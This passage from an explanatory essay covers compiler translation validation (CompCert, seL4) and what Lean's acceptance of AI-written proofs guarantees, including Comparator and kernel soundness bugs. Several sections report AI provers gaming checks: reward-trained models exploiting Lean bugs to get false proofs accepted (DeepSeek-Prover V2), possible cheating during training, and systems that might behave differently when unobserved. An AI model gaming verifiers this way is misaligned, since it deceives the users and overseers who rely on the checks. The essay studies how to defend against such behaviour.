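The validator compares the blocks' final values and also records every operation that each block performs. It rejects the new block if it performs an operation that the old block doesn't. Comparing only the final values would miss the difference between "x = 1" and "x = x / 0; x = 1". Both assign 1 to x last, but the second crashes at the division. If the old block finishes without crashing, all its operations succeeded, so the new block, which performs no others, finishes too.

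The validator treats memory as a single value, so it rejects some correct reorderings. Writing 1 to address p and then 2 to address q gives store(store(M₀, p₀, 1), q₀, 2). Swapping the two writes gives a different expression, even if p and q are different addresses and the order doesn't matter.

Tristan and Leroy also proved a validator correct for a scheduler that moves instructions across branches, and the validator caught a bug in their first version of that scheduler. The two validators and their proofs took one person-year and about 11,000 lines of Rocq. In most of their tests, validation took roughly as long as scheduling or a few times longer, but for an encryption program it took about 10 times as long, possibly because the expressions can double in size with each instruction. After 30 instructions that each add the previous result to itself, the full expression has over a billion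 terms.

The official version of CompCert doesn't use these schedulers. It leaves instructions roughly in source order, according to Monniaux (2023) in *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*. His group's version reorders them with an unproved scheduler, then validates the result with a check that has been proved correct and is based on the same kind of symbolic execution.

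### Checking where variables are stored

CompCert's intermediate code can use any number of variables, but a processor has few registers. The register allocator assigns each value to a register or to memory at each point in the program. It also adds instructions that move values between the two and deletes copies that are no longer needed. Finding the best assignment is NP-complete, so compilers use heuristics.

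In *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, Rideau and Leroy (2010) proved that a validator for register allocation is correct. The allocator supplies a small witness, a map from the new instructions to the old ones. The validator first checks that matching instructions perform the same operation and lead to matching instructions. It then works backwards through the program to determine which variables must equal which locations.

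The source below calculates (x + y)·x. The target receives x in register A and y in register B, and must return its result in A.

```
Source                 Target

z = x + y              B = A + B
w = z * x              A = B * A
return w               return
```

1. At the return, the target's result is right if w = A.
2. The multiplication makes w = A true if its inputs agree, so z = B and x = A must hold before it.
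3. The addition makes z = B true if x = A and y = B hold before it. It changes neither x nor A, so x = A stays true.
4. The function receives x in A and y in B, so both equations hold at the start, and the validator accepts.

Suppose the allocator puts z in A although x is still needed. The target is then A = A + B followed by A = A * A. Before the multiplication, A must equal both z and x. The addition overwrites A but does not change x, so x = A is no longer guaranteed and the validator rejects the target code. For x = 2 and y = 3, the source returns 10 and the faulty target returns 25.

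### Why the validator was easier to prove

Rideau and Leroy's validator has 350 lines of code and a 900-line proof. They estimate that completely verifying CompCert's original register allocation requires more than 10,000 lines of proof, including Sandrine Blazy, Benoît Robillard and Andrew Appel's separate proof of its graph-colouring algorithm.

A proof about the allocator has to cover every step of its heuristic and show that it never gives one location to two different values that the program still needs. The validator's proof needs only a few facts about how an assignment affects an equation such as x = A. However, a direct proof can show that register allocation never fails, while Rideau and Leroy can't rule out that their validator will reject correct code. The validator raised no false alarms on CompCert's test programs, caught several mistakes in a new allocator, and added 6% to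 compilation time.

There is no such comparison for scheduling. Tristan and Leroy believed a direct proof would be much harder, but admitted they had no experience to support this.

An intern in Inria's Gallium group later used the register validator to try out an unusual allocator based on integer linear programming. He had to update the validator because CompCert's languages had changed, but he didn't have to prove anything about the allocator. With the new allocator, CompCert took about five minutes to compile a set of benchmarks that normally took two seconds, and the resulting programs were not consistently faster, so proving the allocator correct would have been a lot of work for little benefit. Hasp Project's *Progress in Formal Verification of Compilers* (2024) gives register allocation as an example of a CompCert pass that uses translation validation.

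### What random testing found in CompCert

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert had errors too, but the five that Sewell, Myreen and Klein count in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* were all in the unproved front end, which turns the source text into the form that the proved passes receive. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find wrong code from the development version of CompCert, although Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time looking. In a passage that Hasp Project quotes, they call the absence of bugs in the middle of the compiler "striking", because they had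 found such bugs in every other compiler they tested.

CompCert does little optimization, so it has fewer places for bugs than GCC or LLVM. But the same tool found bugs in every other compiler's optimizer, which is good evidence that CompCert's proofs prevented errors in the parts they covered.

CompCert's developers have since extended the proofs. For example, AbsInt's *CompCert changelog* lists formally verified handling of bit-fields, which are parts of a data structure that occupy only a few bits. Bugs still turn up in the compiler's early and late stages. According to NewReleases' *AbsInt/CompCert v3.17*, the February 2026 release fixed a type conversion in switch statements and minor errors in calculations that the front end does during compilation. It also fixed a late-stage bug that sometimes made the compiler generate unsupported addressing modes for 64-bit ARM processors.

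In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for use with an avionics computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, developers of critical avionics software could claim credit towards certification for using CompCert.

### Carrying the seL4 proof to the binary

Many projects don't want to give up their existing compiler. John Regehr, who co-wrote the Csmith study, argues in *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* that CompCert "probably does not allow compiler developers to move fast enough" to keep up with new optimizations. He considers translation validation more practical.

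Sewell and colleagues applied translation validation to seL4, an operating system kernel with about 9,500 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. An earlier Isabelle/HOL proof of more than 200,000 lines had shown that the C code meets its specification, but users still had to trust the compiler. The researchers first tried CompCert but found the result unsatisfactory because CompCert's definition of C might differ from the one in the seL4 proof, especially where the kernel deliberately breaks the C standard.

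They therefore took the binary from an unmodified GCC 4.5.1 and compared it with the same formal model of the source that the seL4 proof uses. It then no longer matters whether that model follows the C standard, as long as the binary refines it. The comparison has three stages:

1. A converter turns the C model into a graph of simple steps, with an Isabelle proof that the graph refines the model.
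2. A decompiler in HOL4 derives a formula for what the binary does, and proves it correct for a formal model of the ARM instruction set. For a C function that returns (i + j)/2, the formula adds two registers and shifts the sum right by one bit. Another converter turns the formula into a graph, this time without a proof.
3. A search program looks for a proof that the second graph refines the first, and a checker confirms it using the SMT solvers Z3 and SONOLAR. For loops, the proof uses induction, much like the simulation relations described earlier.

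The validator can assume that the source never dereferences a null pointer or overflows a signed integer, because the earlier proof rules out both. The binary refines the C model, which refines the specification, so the binary also refines the specification.

GCC's optimization level 2 (-O2) is the normal setting for seL4. Level 1 (-O1) makes the kernel's system calls 15–20% slower.

| | -O1 | -O2 |
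|---|---|---|
| Pairs of C and binary functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At -O1, the proofs cover all the C functions that the earlier verification covered. Of the 26 abandoned functions, 21 control the hardware, and the earlier proof left them out too. Three are start-up functions with nested loops, and two belong to an optional fast path that contains hardware operations. At -O2, GCC copies hardware operations into many more functions, and most of the failed proofs involve loops GCC has rearranged.

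Sewell and colleagues also had to change the kernel slightly. For instance, they gave some data types a fixed size because their tools couldn't handle the gaps that GCC would otherwise leave in data structures. They found no bugs in GCC.

Slides by Sewell and colleagues list what the original seL4 proof assumed to be correct: the compiler, the assembly code inside C functions, the hardware, the code that manages the hardware, the boot code and virtual memory. The binary proof removes only the compiler from this list. It shows that GCC translated most of the start-up functions correctly, but nobody had proved that the C code of those functions does what it should. The binary proof also assumes that the kernel's code, data and stack start out in memory reserved for them, and that the binary file is loaded correctly. The ARM model has passed extensive tests against real processors, but nobody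 has proved that it matches them.

Unlike Tristan and Leroy's validators, the seL4 checker has no correctness proof, so a successful check applies only to that run, and its guarantee depends on the checker's code and the SMT solvers. *Formal replay of translation validation for highly optimised c* acknowledges that using highly optimized solvers "raises a question of correctness" and describes work in progress on repeating the check inside Isabelle/HOL, so that users would no longer have to trust the solvers.

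## What Lean's acceptance of an AI-written proof or program guarantees

A neural network produces a proof by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, but checking the proof doesn't require reading them. The soundness formula doesn't refer to the producer, so a sound checker's result is equally reliable whether the network reasoned its way to the proof, remembered it or found it by luck.

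In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The task was to translate an existing paper proof into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of AI agents did this in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines, and that experts concluded the formalization worked. Reading those lines at one per second, without sleep, would take 150 days. But the theorem fits on one line and mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can quickly confirm that Lean checked the right statement.

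Few research theorems are so easy to state, and many AI-written proofs come without a Lean version.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that "many of the proofs" come with Lean versions and that more will follow. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share at 42%, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third.

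OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). All three were among the manuscripts without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics.

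Someone has to referee the manuscripts that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that Lean hasn't checked, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Poor writing slows refereeing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

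Manuscripts can also depend on each other. A 62-page proof about equations with fractional solutions relies on two other new results from the same release, and neither had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An error in either result could invalidate the proof, as happened with the sign error.

For results with a Lean proof, the remaining work is to compare the formal statement with the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. They were less worried about one of the most important results, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The manuscript has 199 pages, but the Lean statement has nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves "little room for rigging". Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

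### What remains to check after Lean accepts

In *Checking large AI generated projects*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) lists what can still be wrong with a large AI-written proof that Lean accepts.

The largest item is Pollack's second question, what the theorem means. Readers have to check the statement and every definition it uses, some of which the AI system may have written. New notation can change what a familiar formula means, and an assumption placed earlier in the file can become part of the theorem. Rute suggests testing each definition with small theorems that only the intended definition would satisfy. An AI system can prove these theorems, since Lean checks those proofs too.

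Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and most of Mathlib needs only three standard ones. A proof with a gap contains the placeholder `sorry`, which appears in this list as an extra axiom. An author may have a good reason to assume an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but readers then need other grounds for believing it.

Lean's kernel can calculate, but slowly, so some proofs use the tactic `native_decide`, which compiles a program, runs it and takes the answer as an axiom. This adds the compiler and the compiled code to the trusted base. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function for extracting part of a text that behaved differently when compiled. When the function was used to extract one byte at an extremely distant position, its definition in Lean's logic gave the empty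 text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The two methods of evaluation therefore proved contradictory statements about whether the result was empty, and from this contradiction Trail of Bits derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The kernel had worked correctly, and `#print axioms` listed the extra axiom. Lean's developers merged a first fix within about three hours and removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report. But serious projects do use `native_decide`. In July 2025 the company Harmonic announced Lean solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The solutions relied on `native_decide`, and Kim Morrison checked each use by hand before concluding that they were fine.

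Finally, users can write their own tactics in Lean, so compiling a Lean file can run programs that its author put there. These programs run alongside the checker and can interfere with it. Niels Voss collected examples in the discussion that Rute (2025) started with *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. In 2023 Jannis Limperg wrote a program that added a proof of False, and `#print axioms` did not reveal the problem. The tool lean4checker now guards against this by rechecking the stored proofs with the kernel, without running the author's tactics.

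An AI system can find such weaknesses without anyone intending it to. Developers often train a model to write proofs by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts one, which also rewards any trick that gets a false proof accepted. In April 2025 a forum user noticed that some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model trained to write Lean, were invalid. They exploited a bug in an old version of Lean, in which a failed search command could close the goal with `sorry` without warning. Running `#print axioms` would have exposed them. Such a model is much more like the contractors who worried Mark Adams than the honest users Paulson had in mind.

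### How Comparator handles these risks

Lean's developers built Comparator to check proofs from producers that nobody trusts. It works as follows:

1. Somebody the user trusts writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement and any new definitions it needs, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Comparator compiles the untrusted solution in a sandbox, which limits what programs in the file can do to the rest of the computer. It then exports the result as plain data, a list of definitions, statements and proof terms that can't run any commands.
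3. It compares the exported theorem, and every definition the statement depends on, with the challenge file. It also checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has allowed.
4. It passes the exported proof to a fresh copy of the kernel, which no program in the solution has had a chance to alter.

The comparison in step 3 detects whether the producer has weakened a definition or added an assumption. The axiom test catches `sorry` and, unless the user has allowed it, `native_decide`. Limperg's trick fails in step 4 because the kernel itself has to check the proof of False.

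Comparator doesn't write the challenge file, so Rute wants the Lean community to prepare such files for well-known open problems before anyone claims to have solved them. That way, the claimant doesn't choose the target. In December 2025 he wasn't sure anybody was using Comparator. By August 2026 OpenAI was supplying challenge files with ten of its own Lean proofs, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes. A challenge file from the producer makes the check easier to repeat, but someone outside the company still has to read the file.

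Timothy Chow, replying to Rute, thinks famous conjectures are the easier case. Many people have examined Lean's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean version of a lemma in a new preprint has not had that scrutiny, and an ordinary referee would struggle to tell whether it means the same thing as the original. Step 4 also relies on the kernel, and kernels have had soundness bugs.

### A Lean proof that doesn't match its paper

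In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The company claimed that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the argument, and formalisation and verification took another 17. The company described the Lean files as formalisations of the results in its paper.

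*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares a paper with its Lean formalization. One lemma in that paper concerns an equation that has to be solved for a function φ, given a function F. The paper claims that bounds on F and its first m + 4 derivatives give a bound on the first m derivatives of φ. The closest theorem in the Lean files needs bounds on m + 5 derivatives of F. For m = 0, suppose that F and its first four derivatives are small but its fifth is huge. The paper's lemma then implies that φ is small, while the Lean theorem gives only a huge bound on φ, which is of little use. Lean correctly accepted the theorem it was given, but that theorem is weaker than the paper's lemma.

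The difference arises because the proofs sum a series in different ways. Elsewhere, the Lean version of an estimate contains a quantity that doesn't appear in the paper's version, so neither can simply replace the other.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers therefore have good grounds to believe the final theorem, but the Lean check doesn't establish that the paper's lemmas and reasoning, which mathematicians want to learn from, are correct.

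Translating a proof into Lean can hide an error in the original. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression itself is 1. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was sound.

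Developers of translation systems may even consider such repairs a feature. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* reports that Math, Inc. turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, and that its systems can correct minor errors in papers. A repair helps a reader who wants to know whether the theorem holds, as long as the system also reports what it changed.

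Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Neither this result nor a few chosen examples show how often translations go wrong in practice. The quality of translations has varied a lot even within 2026. Quanta Magazine says that a May paper from Meta claiming to formalise 26 textbooks was "riddled with errors", whereas independent experts were satisfied with the much larger formalisations that the start-up Axiom Math announced in November.

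### lean-zip, a verified program with two bugs nearby

An AI system can also write a program in Lean and a proof that the program meets a specification. In lean-zip, ten AI agents did this for zlib, a widely used data compression format. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) gives back the original.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), kirancodes tested the program by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of altered or damaged inputs to see whether it fails. A Claude agent set up 16 fuzzers. kirancodes had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up early. In 105 million runs over about 19 hours, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside it.

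The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, using the 24 for bookkeeping. The sum was a 64-bit number, which can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A 156-byte archive file whose listed content size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

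The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. It tried to reserve as much memory as the file's stated size without checking that size, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes crashed the program. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service. Nobody had written any theorems about this part, so no proof was wrong. The runtime bug was different because the proofs assumed that the runtime worked.

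The result resembles what random testing found in CompCert, where the errors were in the unproved front end. But it is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs, because the tools mainly tested for memory errors and crashes, while the theorem is about getting the right data back. Lean's language rules already prevent most memory errors in ordinary Lean code, even without theorems.

### Which acceptable output the producer picks

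The round-trip theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original. It would hold even if "compress" and "decompress" both returned their input unchanged. lean-zip's further proofs about the compression method rule out this trivial solution, but even a long specification usually allows many different programs. One might be fast on all inputs, and another might become extremely slow on files containing a certain phrase. Unless the specification covers running time, the checker accepts both, and the producer decides which one the user gets.

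A checker rejects any output that doesn't meet the specification, but the producer can still choose among the outputs that do. How much choice that leaves depends on the specification. A producer asked to factorise 8051 into primes can choose only the order of the factors. A request for a program to manage a hospital's appointments leaves many choices open, and some of them may favour aims that the user doesn't share.

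Lean's acceptance of a proof is also no evidence of the aims of the system that wrote it. A system that aims to give its users correct theorems could submit the same proof as one that aims only to be rewarded for an accepted file. Even after a thousand accepted proofs, the system's next answer may be in a form that nobody checks, and a system that can detect this might behave differently.

OpenAI's release shows a milder version of this gap, one that doesn't require bad intent. The same model produced both results that passed Lean and the three manuscripts that OpenAI had to withdraw. Accepted proofs also don't show how often a system fails. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model couldn't solve, because readers who see only the successes can't judge how reliable the model is on a new problem.

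### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to check an AI system's actions in the world as well as its proofs and programs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee may be only a limit on the probability of harm.

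Suppose a network controls the valves in a chemical plant. The world model would predict the pressure for each valve setting, including the effect of disturbances such as a failed pump. The specification might be that the pressure never exceeds a set limit. The verifier would let the network change a valve only with a proof that no disturbance in the model could push the pressure over the limit, so nobody would need to know why the network chose that setting.

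Dalrymple has pursued this idea in Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme proposes a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI system's decisions against a model and a specification made for the particular field in which the system is used.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that a proof about the physical world can be no better than the model and measurements behind it. For many of the harms people fear most from AI, no adequate model exists. To prove that a new molecule can't cause a disease, for example, researchers would have to predict its effects on the human body. Social harms are also hard to specify. A rule against AI systems manipulating people would need a mathematical definition that separates manipulation from honest persuasion in every conversation.

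The history of verified software gives this objection some support. Unrealistic models were among Paulson's main complaints. Even the well-tested model used in the Ethereum proofs had a bug, although the Ethereum virtual machine, unlike a human body or a society, has an exact written definition.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model, but reply that the model doesn't have to be exact or cover the whole world. It can allow for more outcomes than will really occur, so that a proof still holds if the truth lies within that range. AI systems could help write the models and specifications, which people could then examine, unlike the assumptions hidden inside a network. Engineers already rely on such models to certify aircraft and power stations.

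This is a good answer for the chemical plant, where engineers understand the physics and can test the model on the real equipment. It is weaker for an AI system that talks to millions of people. A very cautious model of human reactions would allow for harm from almost any message, so the verifier would reject nearly everything, and a less cautious one might leave out a harmful reaction. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a safe fallback when events depart from the model's predictions. An unexpected rise in pressure at the plant could trigger the fallback before anything bursts, but a pathogen or a persuasive lie may do its damage before anyone notices that the model was wrong.

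## The false Collatz disproof of July 2026 and bugs in proof checkers

A guarantee can fail even when the model and the specification are right, because the program that checks the proof may have a bug. In July 2026, two Lean checkers accepted a supposed proof of a statement that was not a theorem.

The proof was about the Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old. Take a positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1. Then repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

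On 25 July Ramana Kumar, who works on verified theorem provers, published a Lean "disproof" produced with help from an AI system. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker written in Rust, accepted it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of what followed. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day (Lean, 2026).

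Lean's kernel was missing a type check in its code for nested types, such as trees that hold lists of trees. Nanoda made that check, but the week-old version was missing an unrelated one, so one file got past both checkers.

Someone writing ordinary Lean would not have run into the kernel bug, because the software that prepares source text for the kernel makes the same check and reports an error. Comparator did not protect against a deliberate attack, because it runs a fresh copy of the kernel, which had the same bug.

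The developers call this an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. That seems fair, since the kernel had accepted an expression with the wrong type. But *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by two formal-methods specialists, complains that Lean's type theory is still defined implicitly by "whatever the kernel accepts". Where nobody has written the rules down, people can't tell whether odd behaviour is a mistake in the code or part of the logic.

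Kumar published the false proof partly to publicise his company, which uses Candle, a verified prover that he helped to write. According to the same essay, anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. But experts read a claim to have settled the Collatz conjecture within hours, and they might never read a false lemma in a 200,000-line proof about a smart contract.

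### The case for several kernels

In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued for several independent kernels, so that disagreements between them would expose bugs. Nanoda, one such kernel, had already exposed an arithmetic bug this way in 2022.

In spring 2026 researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel. These counts aren't a fair ranking of the systems, because experts had given the researchers better tips on where to look in Rocq. Finding none in Lean's kernel was also weak evidence that it was sound, as Lean's users learned a few months later.

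The Collatz bug was the second soundness bug in Lean's kernel that month. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) fixed it on 22 July. An attacker could exploit that first bug only from a program running in the same process as the kernel, and an attacker with such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect people who used Comparator.

For comparison, *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) says that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the July fix, suggests that the bugs in Lean and nanoda were found around the same time because models had become strong enough to find them. His explanation also fits the mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code made public in September, which Trail of Bits found while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

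Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug publicly, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that his model had seen Chen's report. If it had, fixing the bug in public helped someone attack users who hadn't updated yet. Lean's release note therefore tells people who have to handle malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well as Lean.

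### How independent are separately written checkers?

If two checkers each wrongly accept one in 1,000 of the invalid proofs that people produce by accident, and their errors are unrelated, about one in a million of those proofs will get past both. If the checkers tend to fail on the same proofs, up to one in 1,000 could get past both.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that errors in separately written programs are unrelated. They ran 27 programs, written separately by different people from one specification, on a million inputs each. The programs were individually very reliable. But people working separately still make mistakes in the same difficult places, so more than one program failed on the same input much more often than would happen if the failures were independent.

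Copying code between checkers can also copy its bugs. Lean4lean had the July bug because Carneiro had ported the affected code from the official kernel. Using it as a second checker therefore gave no protection against the bug, whereas an up-to-date nanoda did. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* now warns that it is "not really an independent implementation".

Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs Lean checkers on a shared set of tests. In February, *Kernel Arena Update* (Breitner, 2026) reported that it had five separate checkers, three of them complete. By late November, the site listed 36, including programs in COBOL, Fortran and TeX, though some were forks or ports of others. The fastest checked Mathlib in the equivalent of about one minute of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel, so time is no longer much of a reason to skip a second check.

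Nine of the 36 checkers wrongly accepted at least one of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs, and six of those nine accepted the same one. Judging by their names, the six include two pairs of closely related programs, so perhaps only four are separate. Taking the lower count from each pair, these four accepted 2, 2, 3 and 4 invalid proofs. If the errors had fallen at random among the 97 tests, the chance of all four accepting the same one would be about 1 in 19,000. The overlap could come from hidden copying or, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, from programmers independently making mistakes on the same hard problem. The shared test concerns nested types, which are hard to get right.

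The official kernel rejects all 97. This shows that it avoids mistakes people have already thought of, but the Collatz file exploited one they hadn't. Developers' descriptions of their own checkers are even weaker evidence. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls that program "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the same version accepted two invalid proofs in the Arena's tests.

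Some checkers also reject valid proofs. Lean4lean rejects seven of the 150 valid proofs in the Arena's suite, including a 1.5-gigabyte file named navier-stokes-euler that the official kernel accepts. A user who requires every checker to accept a proof would sometimes reject a valid one, so somebody has to investigate each disagreement.

### A producer that looks for gaps

The one-in-a-million calculation applies to accidents, not to a producer that searches for false statements the checkers will accept. Such a producer can get a false statement past two checkers with different bugs by writing one file that triggers both, as the Collatz file did.

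Suppose an attacker needs a month to find a usable bug in each checker. Getting past two checkers then takes about two months, plus the work of combining the bugs. Protection against attacks therefore grows roughly by addition with each checker, whereas protection against accidents grows by multiplication. A second kernel is still worth having, because fixing either bug stops the attack.

Training on Lean's verdicts may already have created producers of this kind. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, but according to the essay, it is unclear whether people deliberately searched for all of them or a model found some while cheating in training.

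The essay appeared by early September 2026, and its two authors have a $256 bet. One of them, Max, predicts that within a year of the essay, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, that at least two experienced Lean programmers will discuss it, and that nobody will discover the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

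Thomas, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, bets against this. He too expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he doubts that experts would be slow to notice, because he thinks tricks of this kind are brittle. For example, if someone writes out the malformed declaration from the Collatz file as ordinary source text, Lean reports an error at once. Experts can also use any tool they like to safely examine the data that Comparator exports. Max replies from his experience in security that nobody can rule out a clever attack, and that code can be very hard for people to read.

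The quick exposure of the Collatz file supports Thomas only a little, because Kumar wasn't trying to hide the trick. Thomas concedes that a small exploit inside a huge proof is a "completely different story", and models can now easily write a hundred million lines of code.

### Paulson's answer

Lawrence Paulson responded to the false disproof in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He begins by saying he does not want to gloat, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and may have more tomorrow. According to readers' discussion on Hacker News, he objects that systems such as Lean and Rocq build too much into the kernel, including recursive functions and inductive types.

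*Inductive datatypes in HOL* (Berghofer and Wenzel, 1999) distinguishes three ways to provide inductive types. A system can assume the properties of each new type as axioms, which risks a contradiction. It can make inductive types part of the logic, as Rocq does and Lean now does. Or it can construct each new type from existing ones and prove its properties, as Isabelle/HOL does. The paper describes how Isabelle/HOL does this even for types that refer to themselves indirectly through other types.

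In Isabelle/HOL, the code that constructs nested types is outside the kernel, so if it omitted a check, a later step would fail with an error. In Lean, the same omission produced a proof of False. One Hacker News reader objected that every proof assistant needs code to do this logic, whether or not people call it a kernel. That is true, but a mistake in that code is much less dangerous when the code is outside the kernel.

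Lean's history gives Paulson some support. On Lean Zulip (2024), the contributor Arthur Adjedj said he believed that Lean 3 had translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. If so, the version with no reported soundness bugs also had less in its kernel. But nobody was attacking Lean 3 with the models of 2026, so it is hard to know how much the smaller kernel contributed to that record. A small kernel also isn't a complete defence. Isabelle's kernel did not handle nested types, yet it accepted the circular definitions of c and τ.

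People who prefer the larger kernels want them to do calculations, which keeps proofs short. HOL Light's kernel does almost none, so users have to carry out the equivalent reasoning through its basic rules.

Paulson connects large kernels with the decision to keep proof objects, which he calls "completely unnecessary and a huge waste of space" in *Why don't you use dependent types?* (2025). In the July incident, the bug was in machinery that he would move out of the kernel, but the proof objects were useful. Because Lean stores them, anyone could check the Collatz file with a current version of nanoda and see it rejected. With an LCF-style system, a sceptic would have had to wait for a repaired kernel.

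Lean could in principle keep its proof objects and still shrink the part that people have to trust. Breitner's project lean-inductive-models takes steps towards translating Lean's inductive types into simpler ones and checking each translation, much as a validator checks each run of a compiler. An Arena entry called ind-models, apparently based on this project, rejects all 97 invalid proofs, accepts all 150 valid ones and takes 7% longer than the official kernel on Mathlib.

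### The Lean developers' answer

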